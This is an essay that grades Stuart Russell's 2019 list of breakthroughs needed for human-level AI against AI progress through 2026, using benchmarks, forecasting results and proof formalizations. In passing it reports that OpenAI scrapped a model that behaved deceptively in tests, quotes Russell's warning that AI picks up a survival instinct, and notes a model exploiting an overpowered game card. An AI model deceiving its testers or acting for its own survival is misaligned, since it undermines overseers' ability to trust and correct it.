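# Stuart Russell's 2019 list of breakthroughs needed for human-level AI, scored against progress to the end of 2026

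## Russell's 2019 list and how it can be scored

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers about keeping control of machines more capable than people, he spent about fifteen pages on what AI still lacked. He named four abilities that AI would need to reach human level, meaning to match humans across the full range of tasks. He thought these abilities would take "conceptual breakthroughs", a phrase from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, for new ideas that more data, money or computing power cannot replace.

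The first ability is language and common sense. Russell wanted machines that understand what they read well enough to build up knowledge from it, which requires everyday knowledge that no text spells out. The second is cumulative learning of concepts and theories, which means using earlier knowledge to learn more and forming new concepts, as physicists did with mass, charge and the electron. The third, discovering actions, requires a machine to find for itself the large units of behaviour people plan with, such as applying for a visa, each of which may consist of millions of small movements. The last, managing mental activity, means deciding what to think about and for how long. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, and Russell had published a book on limited rationality with Eric Wefald in 1991.

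He did not give the four equal weight. On page 90 he called discovering actions the most important step towards human-level AI.

### The claims around the list

Russell wrote on page 78 that reaching human-level AI is "not a matter of spending money" on engineers, data and computers. He dismissed charts that project the growth of computing power past the insect, mouse and human brains, because a faster machine with the wrong method only reaches the wrong answer sooner. He imagined a team of the leading experts, with unlimited resources, combining all the best ideas of the day into one system. He expected the result to fail. It would not understand what was going on around it, could not predict the consequences of its own actions, and would not know what people wanted. He made his list by asking how such a system would fail and what would have to be fixed.

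The number of missing ideas mattered to Russell for safety, because if superintelligence were only one idea away, it could arrive with no warning. In September 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of energy from the atom, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell was "fairly confident" of some breathing space because he counted several missing ideas.

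Russell wrote of breakthroughs beyond these four, "There may be more, but not very many more." At the end of the list (pages 92 and 93), he imagined a system that combined the new abilities with everything researchers already knew how to do, and found it "not obvious that anything else of great significance is missing". He added that the only way to be sure was to build it. He limited the claim to how effectively a system achieves its objectives, leaving open whether those objectives are good.

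Russell was much less willing to give dates. Earlier forecasts had gone badly wrong (in 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do), there is no clear threshold to cross, and nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. He quoted McCarthy's 1977 estimate of five to 500 years. His own figure was "say, eighty years", which he called considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's view. That figure was for superintelligent AI, while the surveys he compared it with asked about human-level AI. He saw little distance between the two. He later explained in his 2022 *Daedalus* essay *If We Succeed* that by the time a system is general, its speed, memory and capacity to take in data will already have put it far ahead of people in many areas.

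Russell put the list under the heading "Conceptual Breakthroughs to Come", but he was less sure that some of the items needed a breakthrough. He suspected that there might be no single breakthrough for language, because the basic process, in which a program reads, learns and then reads harder things, already seemed right to him. He thought the discovery of new actions, another item on the list, could come at any moment, "just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way". This is a little hard to reconcile with the team of experts who combine all the best ideas and fail. The two passages are consistent if "the right way" is itself the missing idea, but then it is hard to distinguish a breakthrough from good engineering.

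### The systems that came after

Most of the systems one would now use to test the list came out after the book, and five terms are enough to describe them.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Russell traced the idea to the mathematician Andrey Markov in 1913 in his written testimony to a US Senate hearing in July 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), and described how the text improves when a model looks back at more words. A model that only counts pairs of words produces text that is not much like English. One that looks back three words writes passable grammar but no coherent meaning. The ChatGPT of that time looked back about 3,000 words, and Russell called its text "extraordinarily coherent". Researchers took notice of large language models in 2020, with OpenAI's GPT-3, and the public did at the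 end of 2022, with ChatGPT.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making such a model, in which it learns to predict a vast body of text. It became the usual method for language in 2018, so it was available when Russell wrote. In the smaller stages that follow, the model trains on sample conversations and people rank its answers.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding outcomes instead of giving it examples to copy. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which appeared on television in 1956, learned this way to beat him. The method became famous in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. It was also used in ChatGPT, which learned a measure of quality from people's rankings and then adjusted its answers to score well on that measure.

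Reasoning models combine the two kinds of training. They are language models that have learned, through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Russell had told the senators that language models "cannot deliberate for an extended period" before they produce output, because the input passes through a fixed number of layers of circuitry. That is right for any single word, but a model that writes out intermediate steps gets another pass through the layers with each word and can read its earlier steps as it goes. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models prominent in September 2024, fourteen months after the hearing.

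In Russell's textbook, an "agent" is anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat. In current use, the word means a model that acts in a loop, using tools and receiving the results, until a task is done. In his testimony, Russell mentioned an early example, Auto-GPT. Other developers had built it on GPT-4, and it could carry out multi-step activities without waiting for a person. Agents of this kind came into wide use in 2025, especially for writing software.

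### Russell's later counts

Russell has kept naming missing breakthroughs since 2019, but his list has changed. In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract interview given after the book, he again named four. Three match the book: real understanding of language, cumulative learning, and systems that direct their own thinking. The fourth, reasoning and planning over long time scales, replaced discovering actions, and he called it the most important. He noted that AlphaGo can look sixty or more moves ahead, while a drive to work involves tens of millions of motor decisions. People manage this by thinking at dozens of levels of abstraction, which machines were mostly unable to create.

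The idea behind the item is the same, but the interview words it more loosely than the book. An agent that planned a month's work using only steps it picked up from human language, like "book the flight" or "run the tests", would meet the interview's wording but not the book's, which requires the agent to discover steps of its own.

Instead of the four breakthroughs, Russell's 2022 *Daedalus* essay gave three examples from "a number of areas": language understanding, decisions over long timescales, and the cumulative use of knowledge in learning. It did not mention managing mental activity, but these were only examples, so he may not have dropped it. Russell thought it "overly optimistic" to suppose that more data or computing power would be enough. Language systems already processed thousands of times more text in a few days than anyone has ever read, yet their understanding was still "brittle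 and often parrot-like". He expected that over the coming decade the field would move away from end-to-end deep learning, where one large network learns a whole task from raw data, and back towards systems with separate parts based on logic and probability theory. He granted that few shared this view, and the decade still has some years left.

In his Senate testimony, eight months after ChatGPT's release, Russell said that more data and computing power were unlikely by themselves to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term there for machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way. He said "several conceptual breakthroughs" were still needed and named three: a design that guarantees a consistent internal model of the world, a truly cumulative approach to learning and discovery, and a way to plan and manage activity over long time scales. The world model had replaced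 language, which the list no longer named. This change has some basis in the book, which had asked for a machine that "really understands" language. Russell doubted that ChatGPT did, because it invented facts and contradicted itself on simple matters, though he admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. However, a consistent world model is a requirement about what goes on inside a system, unlike the book's tests, which are mostly about what a system can do.

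Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a written summary of a podcast he recorded in February 2026 ahead of the India AI Impact Summit, reports that he still saw several major breakthroughs between the field and AGI. He rejected the claim that larger language models would be enough, and the later claim that reasoning models with more computing power would be. Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, the surviving version of a news report, quotes him as saying, "I've never really bought into this scaling argument." Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree on the substance. He objected that the field trains circuits, which he considers weaker than programs, and that these need billions of examples where a person needs four or five. He was also surprised that nearly everyone was pursuing the same strategy, which suggests that the swing he had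 forecast in 2022 had not begun. Neither account lists the breakthroughs, so there is no way to match the "several" of 2026 against the four of 2019.

Since September 2026, reports of Russell's views have focused on controlling AI. In the week after OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, he raised the possibility, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, that the problem has no solution. In November he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that freely downloadable models could within a year pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports his warning in New Delhi a week later that AI picks up a survival instinct from the humans it learns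 from. These warnings are consistent with what he said in February, since a system can be very dangerous well short of human level. His latest known count of the breakthroughs still needed is the "several" he gave in February.

### What would count for or against him

Russell's position contains separate claims, and the same evidence can support one while it damages another.

Russell's first claim was that human-level AI requires all four abilities. Only a human-level system that lacked one of them would refute it. If a language model now passes the reading tests in the book, it has met that item on the list, but that doesn't refute his claim that the ability is necessary.

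Russell also said, with hedges, that the four abilities are nearly sufficient for human-level AI. This claim would be refuted if machines had all four and still fell short of human-level AI. That would be hard to establish, because "not very many more" leaves room for one or two further gaps, and Russell denied that there is a clear threshold at which everyone would agree that human-level AI had arrived. Clumsy robots would be weak evidence either way, because he treated dexterity as a separate problem that he expected researchers to solve within about a decade.

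Russell also claimed that money, data and computers would not be enough. Achieving an item on his list counts against this claim if the ability came from scaling up the methods of 2019, and supports it if the ability first required a new idea.

A fair score starts from the tests Russell wrote down in 2019, since his later wordings shift with the technology. Some of these tests are concrete. For language, a machine should read every document available at the end of 1973 and assess, with explanations, the probable outcome of the impeachment process against Richard Nixon. For actions, a robot that knows only that it can send currents to its motors should discover the action of standing up. For cumulative learning, a machine can be compared with the scientific community or, much less demandingly, with an ordinary person over a lifetime. Managing mental activity has only a general standard, which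 is that the system should divide its effort among many sorts of thinking so that it reaches good decisions as quickly as possible. A grade on that item will therefore be more subjective than the others.

An item can be graded as met if systems pass its tests in general, partly met if they pass only some of the tests or pass only in certain fields, and not met otherwise. Each item needs one grade for the end of 2025 and another for December 2026. The first roughly reflects the state of the art when Russell said "several" in February 2026, and the second includes later progress. An ability counts even if it was achieved in a way he did not expect, because the route is judged separately.

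## Language and common sense

People learn most of what they know from other people, through words. Russell put language first because a machine that really understood it could take over the results of thousands of years of learning without repeating the work. The difficulty, which he set out on pages 79 to 82, is that reading requires knowledge that mostly comes from reading. For example, anyone who reads about a roller-skate race must already know that the racers are people wearing skates, and that the "surface" is the ground under their wheels, not the spectators' seats.

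A program might escape the circle by starting with easy text and working up. Russell's example of this going wrong was NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a Carnegie Mellon University program that gathered over 120 million beliefs from the web between 2010 and 2018. It had confidence in only 3 percent of them, and human experts regularly had to remove bad ones, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. Bad beliefs led to bad reading, which led to more bad beliefs. Russell thought reading and knowledge might instead improve each other if programs started with a good deal of hand-coded knowledge and could represent more complicated things than simple facts, such as causes, complex events and other people's beliefs. He also wanted programs to better handle uncertainty about what words and sentences mean.

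### How next-word prediction got round the loop

Language models start with no hand-coded facts and no designed format for storing them, but they have a constant source of correction that NELL lacked. NELL had to decide what a sentence asserted, store the result and rely on it later, and nothing in the next sentence exposed the mistake about Nepal. In pretraining, a language model only guesses the next word, and the text then provides the right answer. The model predicts the following word from the real text, not from its own guess, so a mistake is not carried into the next guess.

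Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for every word in a text and averaging the negative logarithms gives the loss, also called log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wordᵢ | all the words before it)

A lower loss means the model is better at predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Learning grammar lowers the loss, and so does learning facts. A model that has learned the density of copper, one of Russell's examples of factual knowledge, will give more probability to the right figure when a sentence is about to state it. A model that has learned something about wheels and gravel will better predict the words of a story about a cancelled race. Nobody has to separate knowledge of language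 from knowledge of the world, because the same small corrections during training improve both.

Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets it draw on that knowledge. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argues that the techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

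Of Russell's suggestions, the one about uncertainty came closest, since a language model works with probabilities throughout and never has to settle on one reading of a sentence. But this method provides no list of beliefs for an expert to correct, and the training rewards a model for predicting what people write, even when they are wrong.

### School exams and a 15,000-page proof

The easiest of Russell's tests was the school science exam. He cited Project Aristo, the Allen Institute for AI's attempt to build a system that could pass such exams after reading textbooks and study guides, and quoted a fourth-grade question about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is best for a roller-skate race. Aristo reached this goal a month before the book was published. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, which the institute released in September 2019, reported scores of over 90 percent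 on New York's eighth-grade exam and over 83 percent on the twelfth-grade one, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The system built on the language models of the time, so they were already contributing to progress on this part of the list before Russell's book came out.

Russell complained that IBM's Watson, the *Jeopardy!* champion of 2011, could extract simple facts from clear statements but could not build complex knowledge structures from text or answer questions that need long chains of reasoning across several sources. The best evidence on both points comes from mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI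 agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, took 24 days to rewrite the whole proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result is about 43.1 million lines long.

The agents could not simply translate the published record, because it contains mistakes. Most were typographical errors or dropped hypotheses, but 34 deviations were serious enough to need resolving. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the finished proof takes a different route from the published one. Repairing it required following the argument. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* appeared nine days later and formalized a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry.

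In one respect this is the upward spiral Russell hoped for, because each new result builds on earlier ones, as NELL's were meant to. However, Lean rejects any step that does not follow, and no such checker exists for newspapers or court records. The agents also had help with the overall plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the initial blueprint that the team gave the agents, which lays out the milestones of the proof.

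### The Watergate test

Russell's hardest test of reading is to forecast the outcome of the Nixon impeachment from everything available at the end of 1973 and explain the forecast. No checker exists to grade the answers. By the end of 1973, Nixon had fired the special prosecutor, and the public knew he had taped his conversations. The most damaging tape came out only in August 1974, and he resigned within days, before the full House had voted.

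Today's models were trained on all this, and telling them to ignore it does not work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. Some questions concerned events before the end of the models' training data, and the models were told to ignore anything after a given date. Other questions concerned events absent from their training data. The instruction did not make the models forecast as if they lacked the information. For instance, a model told to ignore anything after January 2023 still made a forecast that reflected Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election.

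One way round this is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained only on writing published before 1931. Its predictions were poor. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its output treated a second world war as unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels. Many well-read people in 1930 would have made the same mistake about the war, so that error proves little on its own.

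Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used an earlier cutoff for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. They measured how poorly it predicted short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, using the same kind of score as the loss above. Its prediction error grew for events after 1913, while an ordinary modern model's stayed fairly flat across the centuries. That is good evidence that later knowledge was kept out of the model, but little evidence about its ability to forecast. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult, and Luo and colleagues point out that talkie can name the American president of 1936. None of the historical models they survey has a 1973 cutoff. These models are also small and far weaker than the leading systems, so a failure by one of them would not show that current methods fail.

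The other way is to ask current models about events that have not happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots built on language models compete with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores against the professionals, where zero would mean the two did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically clear human win? |
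|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap was tiny (p = 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time). That does not prove the teams were equal, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But the number of people in the individual top ten fell from nine in the spring to six in the summer. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, though he had argued the opposite a year earlier.

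He thinks the machines still have worse judgment than people and make up for it with reading. In half an hour a model can do research that would take him a week, and one agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This suits the Watergate test, which begins with reading everything. But *Hindcast* (2026), which replayed old prediction markets with all later text withheld, found that looking things up helped only when earlier documents had already discussed what later decided the event. Watergate partly meets that condition. The newspapers of 1973 were full of the fight over the tapes, but the most damaging tape was still secret.

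A single case cannot show how well someone forecasts. A forecaster who gave Nixon a 60 percent chance of surviving might have been sensible but unlucky, so hundreds of questions about the future make a better test than the one Russell chose. The tournaments score the probabilities but not the explanations, which Russell also asked for.

### Common sense

In Russell's variation on the roller-skate question, "sadistic army boot-camp trainers" replace the fourth graders, and blacktop is no longer the best surface. The reader has to work out why, because the text doesn't explain it.

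On standard tests of this kind of knowledge, models caught up with people some time ago. HellaSwag, a benchmark from May 2019, gives the beginning of an everyday scene and asks which of four continuations makes sense. People scored above 95 percent and the best models of the day below 48. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4. Scores for the weaker models that Luo and colleagues compare indicate that the text a model learns from matters as well as its size. TypewriterLM, trained almost entirely on old books, scored 36.1 percent, where guessing would give 25. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, scored 48.8 with under a quarter of TypewriterLM's parameters, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scored 65.9.

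Trick questions have remained difficult for longer. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, written so that the obvious answer is wrong. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent. The best model scored 41.7 percent in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 percent in November 2025. In February 2026 a simpler example spread online, asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash fifty metres away. Several well-known chatbots recommended walking because the distance was short, overlooking the need to bring the car. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the remaining gap with people on such questions has probably narrowed or closed, but that is a guess from their general progress.

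Mistakes like this led Russell to doubt in 2023 whether ChatGPT consults a coherent model of the world when it answers. In one of his examples, it said that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then, when asked differently, that neither is bigger than the other. A system that looked up both sizes in an internal model could not give both answers. This is a fair objection to the ChatGPT of 2023, but it is harder to know what evidence would answer it. Axiom's 43 million lines are consistent, but Lean enforced that consistency from outside. The forecasting results are better evidence, though they cannot show what happens inside the network. A bot with a badly incoherent model of the world should lose to professionals over many questions, and in 2026 the bots lost only narrowly.

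### Whether scale was enough

The transformer, the network design behind almost all language models, dates from 2017, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, eight months before Russell's book came out. If the later models were GPT-2 with more text and chips, then money, data and computers were enough for this item after all. Even if the transformer was itself the breakthrough, it was already available to the imaginary team of experts Russell expected to fail.

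The stronger reply concerns training after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets figures that OpenAI released in November as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest comparison, between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure at all, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

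Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. It also warns that several things changed in those few months, including how much computing power models used while answering. Some of the gain from reasoning models may therefore come from using more computing power to answer questions, instead of using more in training.

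Progress in pretraining itself then sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

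The sudden acceleration suggests better methods as well as greater scale, because more computing power normally brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. The data are limited to 13 models tested on a small sample of OpenAI's own code, not on prose. Mowshowitz also reports, but does not share, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

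McCarthy did not count ordinary research as a conceptual breakthrough, and reinforcement learning was decades old before anyone applied it to language models. So scaling up the methods of 2019 produced most of the progress in reading and everyday knowledge, and Russell was wrong to think that it could not. The long chains of reasoning in the Watergate test and the group-theory proof depended much more on the later training, which combined known ideas in a new way. This fits Russell's suspicion that language might need no single breakthrough.

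### Grades

At the end of 2025, the language and common sense breakthrough had been partly met. Models had long since passed the school exams, but people still did better on trick questions, and professional forecasters had clearly beaten the bots in the most recent tournament. Nobody had yet shown a machine turning a literature the size of the group-theory proof into one connected structure.

As of December 2026, the grade for language and common sense is "met". The grade is weakest on common sense, where the evidence comes from written questions, as it did in Russell's own examples. By 2023, Russell wanted proof that the machine contained a coherent model of the world, and by that standard the grade would be only "partly met".

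## Cumulative learning of concepts and theories

Russell's second item, on pages 82 to 87, is about using the existing knowledge a machine gets from reading to discover something new, then building on the result. His example is LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington state and Louisiana. In September 2015 they detected gravitational waves from two black holes that had merged 1.4 billion years earlier. The distortion of space was tiny, like changing the distance to the nearest star by the width of a hair. The LIGO team could find such a faint signal because they had worked out its exact shape in advance from general relativity, which depended on concepts developed over centuries, such as mass, force and the electromagnetic field.

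In principle, the history of physics can be treated as one enormous learning problem, in which the input is everything people have ever seen and the output is the hypothesis that two black holes merged. Russell wrote that solving this problem with a black box would be the crowning achievement of deep learning, but "it cannot be done". Scientists instead made progress cumulatively, by writing down their findings so that later scientists could start from the books and papers without seeing the original observations.

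### Choosing inputs and inventing concepts

A cumulative learner needs to know which inputs matter. LIGO's model includes the masses of the black holes and leaves out baseball games, while a model of traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge does the opposite. In 2019 human engineers usually chose the inputs, and Russell wanted machines to do it themselves. He thought they would need what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, which is knowledge about what sort of hypothesis is reasonable. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each can guess the contents of the next bag from a single marble. For traffic, the overhypothesis is that the day of the week, the weather, accidents and local events can all affect it, which people can work out without being traffic experts.

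Russell's other requirement, which he thought perhaps more important, was forming new concepts. He imagined a robot learning backgammon by watching people play. It sees that a player usually moves one or two pieces but occasionally three or four, and that the bigger moves follow six rolls: two ones, two twos and so on up to two sixes. If the robot can define a new term, "doubles", for two equal dice, it can replace six cases with one rule. Programs could already do this in simple cases by searching through possible definitions, but a complex theory has far too many to search.

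Language models made the first requirement much easier to meet. Any current chatbot can list what affects traffic on a bridge, because people have written about it often. Choosing the right inputs is harder when nobody has named the relevant theory, and forming the theory from data is harder still.

### A network that learned orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried something close to Russell's black box. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. They gave it only coordinates, with no text or physics. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

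Kepler could also predict orbits, without knowing why planets follow them. To see whether the network had got as far as Newton, the team trained it a little more, this time to predict the force between each planet and its sun. Newton's law gives that force as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. A simple learner that started with the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the method was able to find it.

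The network probably got the forces wrong because it never needed the concept of force to predict positions. A weaker explanation is that it could not work out a planet's mass from coordinates, since that mass barely affects the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by revealing two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. They found something similar with the board game Othello, where a trained network had learned about as much of the board as it needed for its task. When they asked it to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

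This supports Russell's view of the black box, although the network was tiny by current standards. Language models don't start from raw data, since Newton's law is in the textbooks they trained on. The same paper includes a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 observations from each of five solar systems, with the true force given for ten of them and labelled only "outcome". The models had to predict the rest, and most did so poorly. They could have recited the law of gravity if asked, but they lacked the overhypothesis that an unexplained number attached to a planet might depend on its distance from the sun.

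### Circuits and programs

Russell has a general explanation for such failures. A program can loop, so a few lines of code can cover any number of cases. A neural network is a circuit with a fixed number of layers and has no way to express "repeat until". In Go, for example, stones of the same colour form a group if they are connected along the lines of the board. A program can find a group of any size or shape by starting at one stone, adding all its neighbours of the same colour, and repeating until there are no more to add. A circuit has to approximate this rule with a large number of fixed connections, so it needs far more examples and may still go wrong on a shape that was rare in its training data.

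In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer. The weakness remained even after KataGo's developers trained it against the attack. Russell interprets this as showing that KataGo had played millions of games without learning what a group is.

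One reply is that today's systems are no longer fixed circuits. A reasoning model works in a loop when it writes out its steps, and it can also write and run a program. A model that writes the few lines of code needed to find a group of stones in Go has the exact concept, which covers ring-shaped groups as well as all others.

KataGo is a reason not to accept this reply too quickly. It wasn't a pure circuit either, because it searched through many possible continuations before each move. The search didn't correct the network's error, because it relied on the same network to judge the positions it reached. A loop helps only if it computes the concept that the network has got wrong.

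Even so, the reply rebuts the claim about what these systems can express, though it is weaker against the claim about how many examples they need. A circuit still determines which program to write, and training that circuit takes trillions of words, more than anyone could read in hundreds of lifetimes. Russell compared these systems with a person who needs four or five examples, but that person already has years of experience. It would be fairer to compare how quickly that person and a trained model learn something unfamiliar.

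### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, tests this with puzzle games that come without stated rules or goals. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. In this setting, at least, a trained model needs no more experience than a person does.

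According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra also wrote out the mechanics of each game as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. This is very close to the backgammon robot example, because the shorthand contains terms that were not in the input and makes the theory shorter. The concepts are simple, since the designers built the games only from basic notions that need no schooling, but a model that can do this has in substance passed the "doubles" test.

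Newer models have raised the scores again. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released in December, and the table combines them with the September figures.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure given |

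In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other setup, the software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when it gets too long. The large gap between the columns comes from this difference in memory, which is still the weakest part of cumulative learning.

### Where the knowledge is kept

A language model can accumulate knowledge in its weights (its parameters), in the text it is currently processing, or in saved notes and files. Knowledge in the weights is broad and always available, but developers normally fix the weights before release, so the model's later work doesn't change them. The model can immediately use the text it is processing, including its own earlier reasoning, but the space is limited and its contents are lost when the session ends. Notes and files can be kept indefinitely, but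 they contain only what the model wrote down, and it has to find and reread them.

A model can lose what it has worked out between one step and the next. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, did badly at two-dimensional puzzles. The official software had been deleting the model's reasoning after every action and, eventually, the record of its older actions, so the model kept working out the same things again. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output.

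Turning notes into skill is harder. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, over 10 or 30 playthroughs. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of the games would count. An experienced player reached about 20 of the 21 objectives. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached far fewer and showed little sign of improving. They also experimented very little, even though most of their games were practice. Some models used the same type of deck in every practice game.

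Epoch AI then supplied the notes itself, as a strategy guide written by an expert. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later guide with more specific step-by-step instructions helped more. So the models had trouble acting on good advice as well as taking good notes.

Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, summarises an experiment by Yingying Guo and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Thirty-two students played 709 matches of three competitive games, and nearly all of those the team tracked improved on its measures of play (11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9). They mostly moved away from taking the largest immediate gain. Four kinds of AI agent designed to improve themselves made only brief, intermittent progress. Guo's team concluded that the agents reflected on their games but could not turn those reflections into reusable changes in behaviour.

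These results were out of date within months. Epoch AI's author page *Benjamin Ou* reports that in October, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Later models learned from practice in the ordinary way. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, which would take a person 20 to 40 hours.

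That is about how far continual learning, meaning lasting learning after a system has gone into use, has got on the public evidence. It is only one game, and a long way from a human lifetime. The learning also seems to depend on written records rather than changes to the weights. By Russell's own account of science, relying on records doesn't disqualify it, because physicists too inherited only what their predecessors wrote down. But ordinary people also learn a great deal from practice that they could never put into words, and notes are a poor substitute for that.

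### Discoveries

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts the proof at around 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

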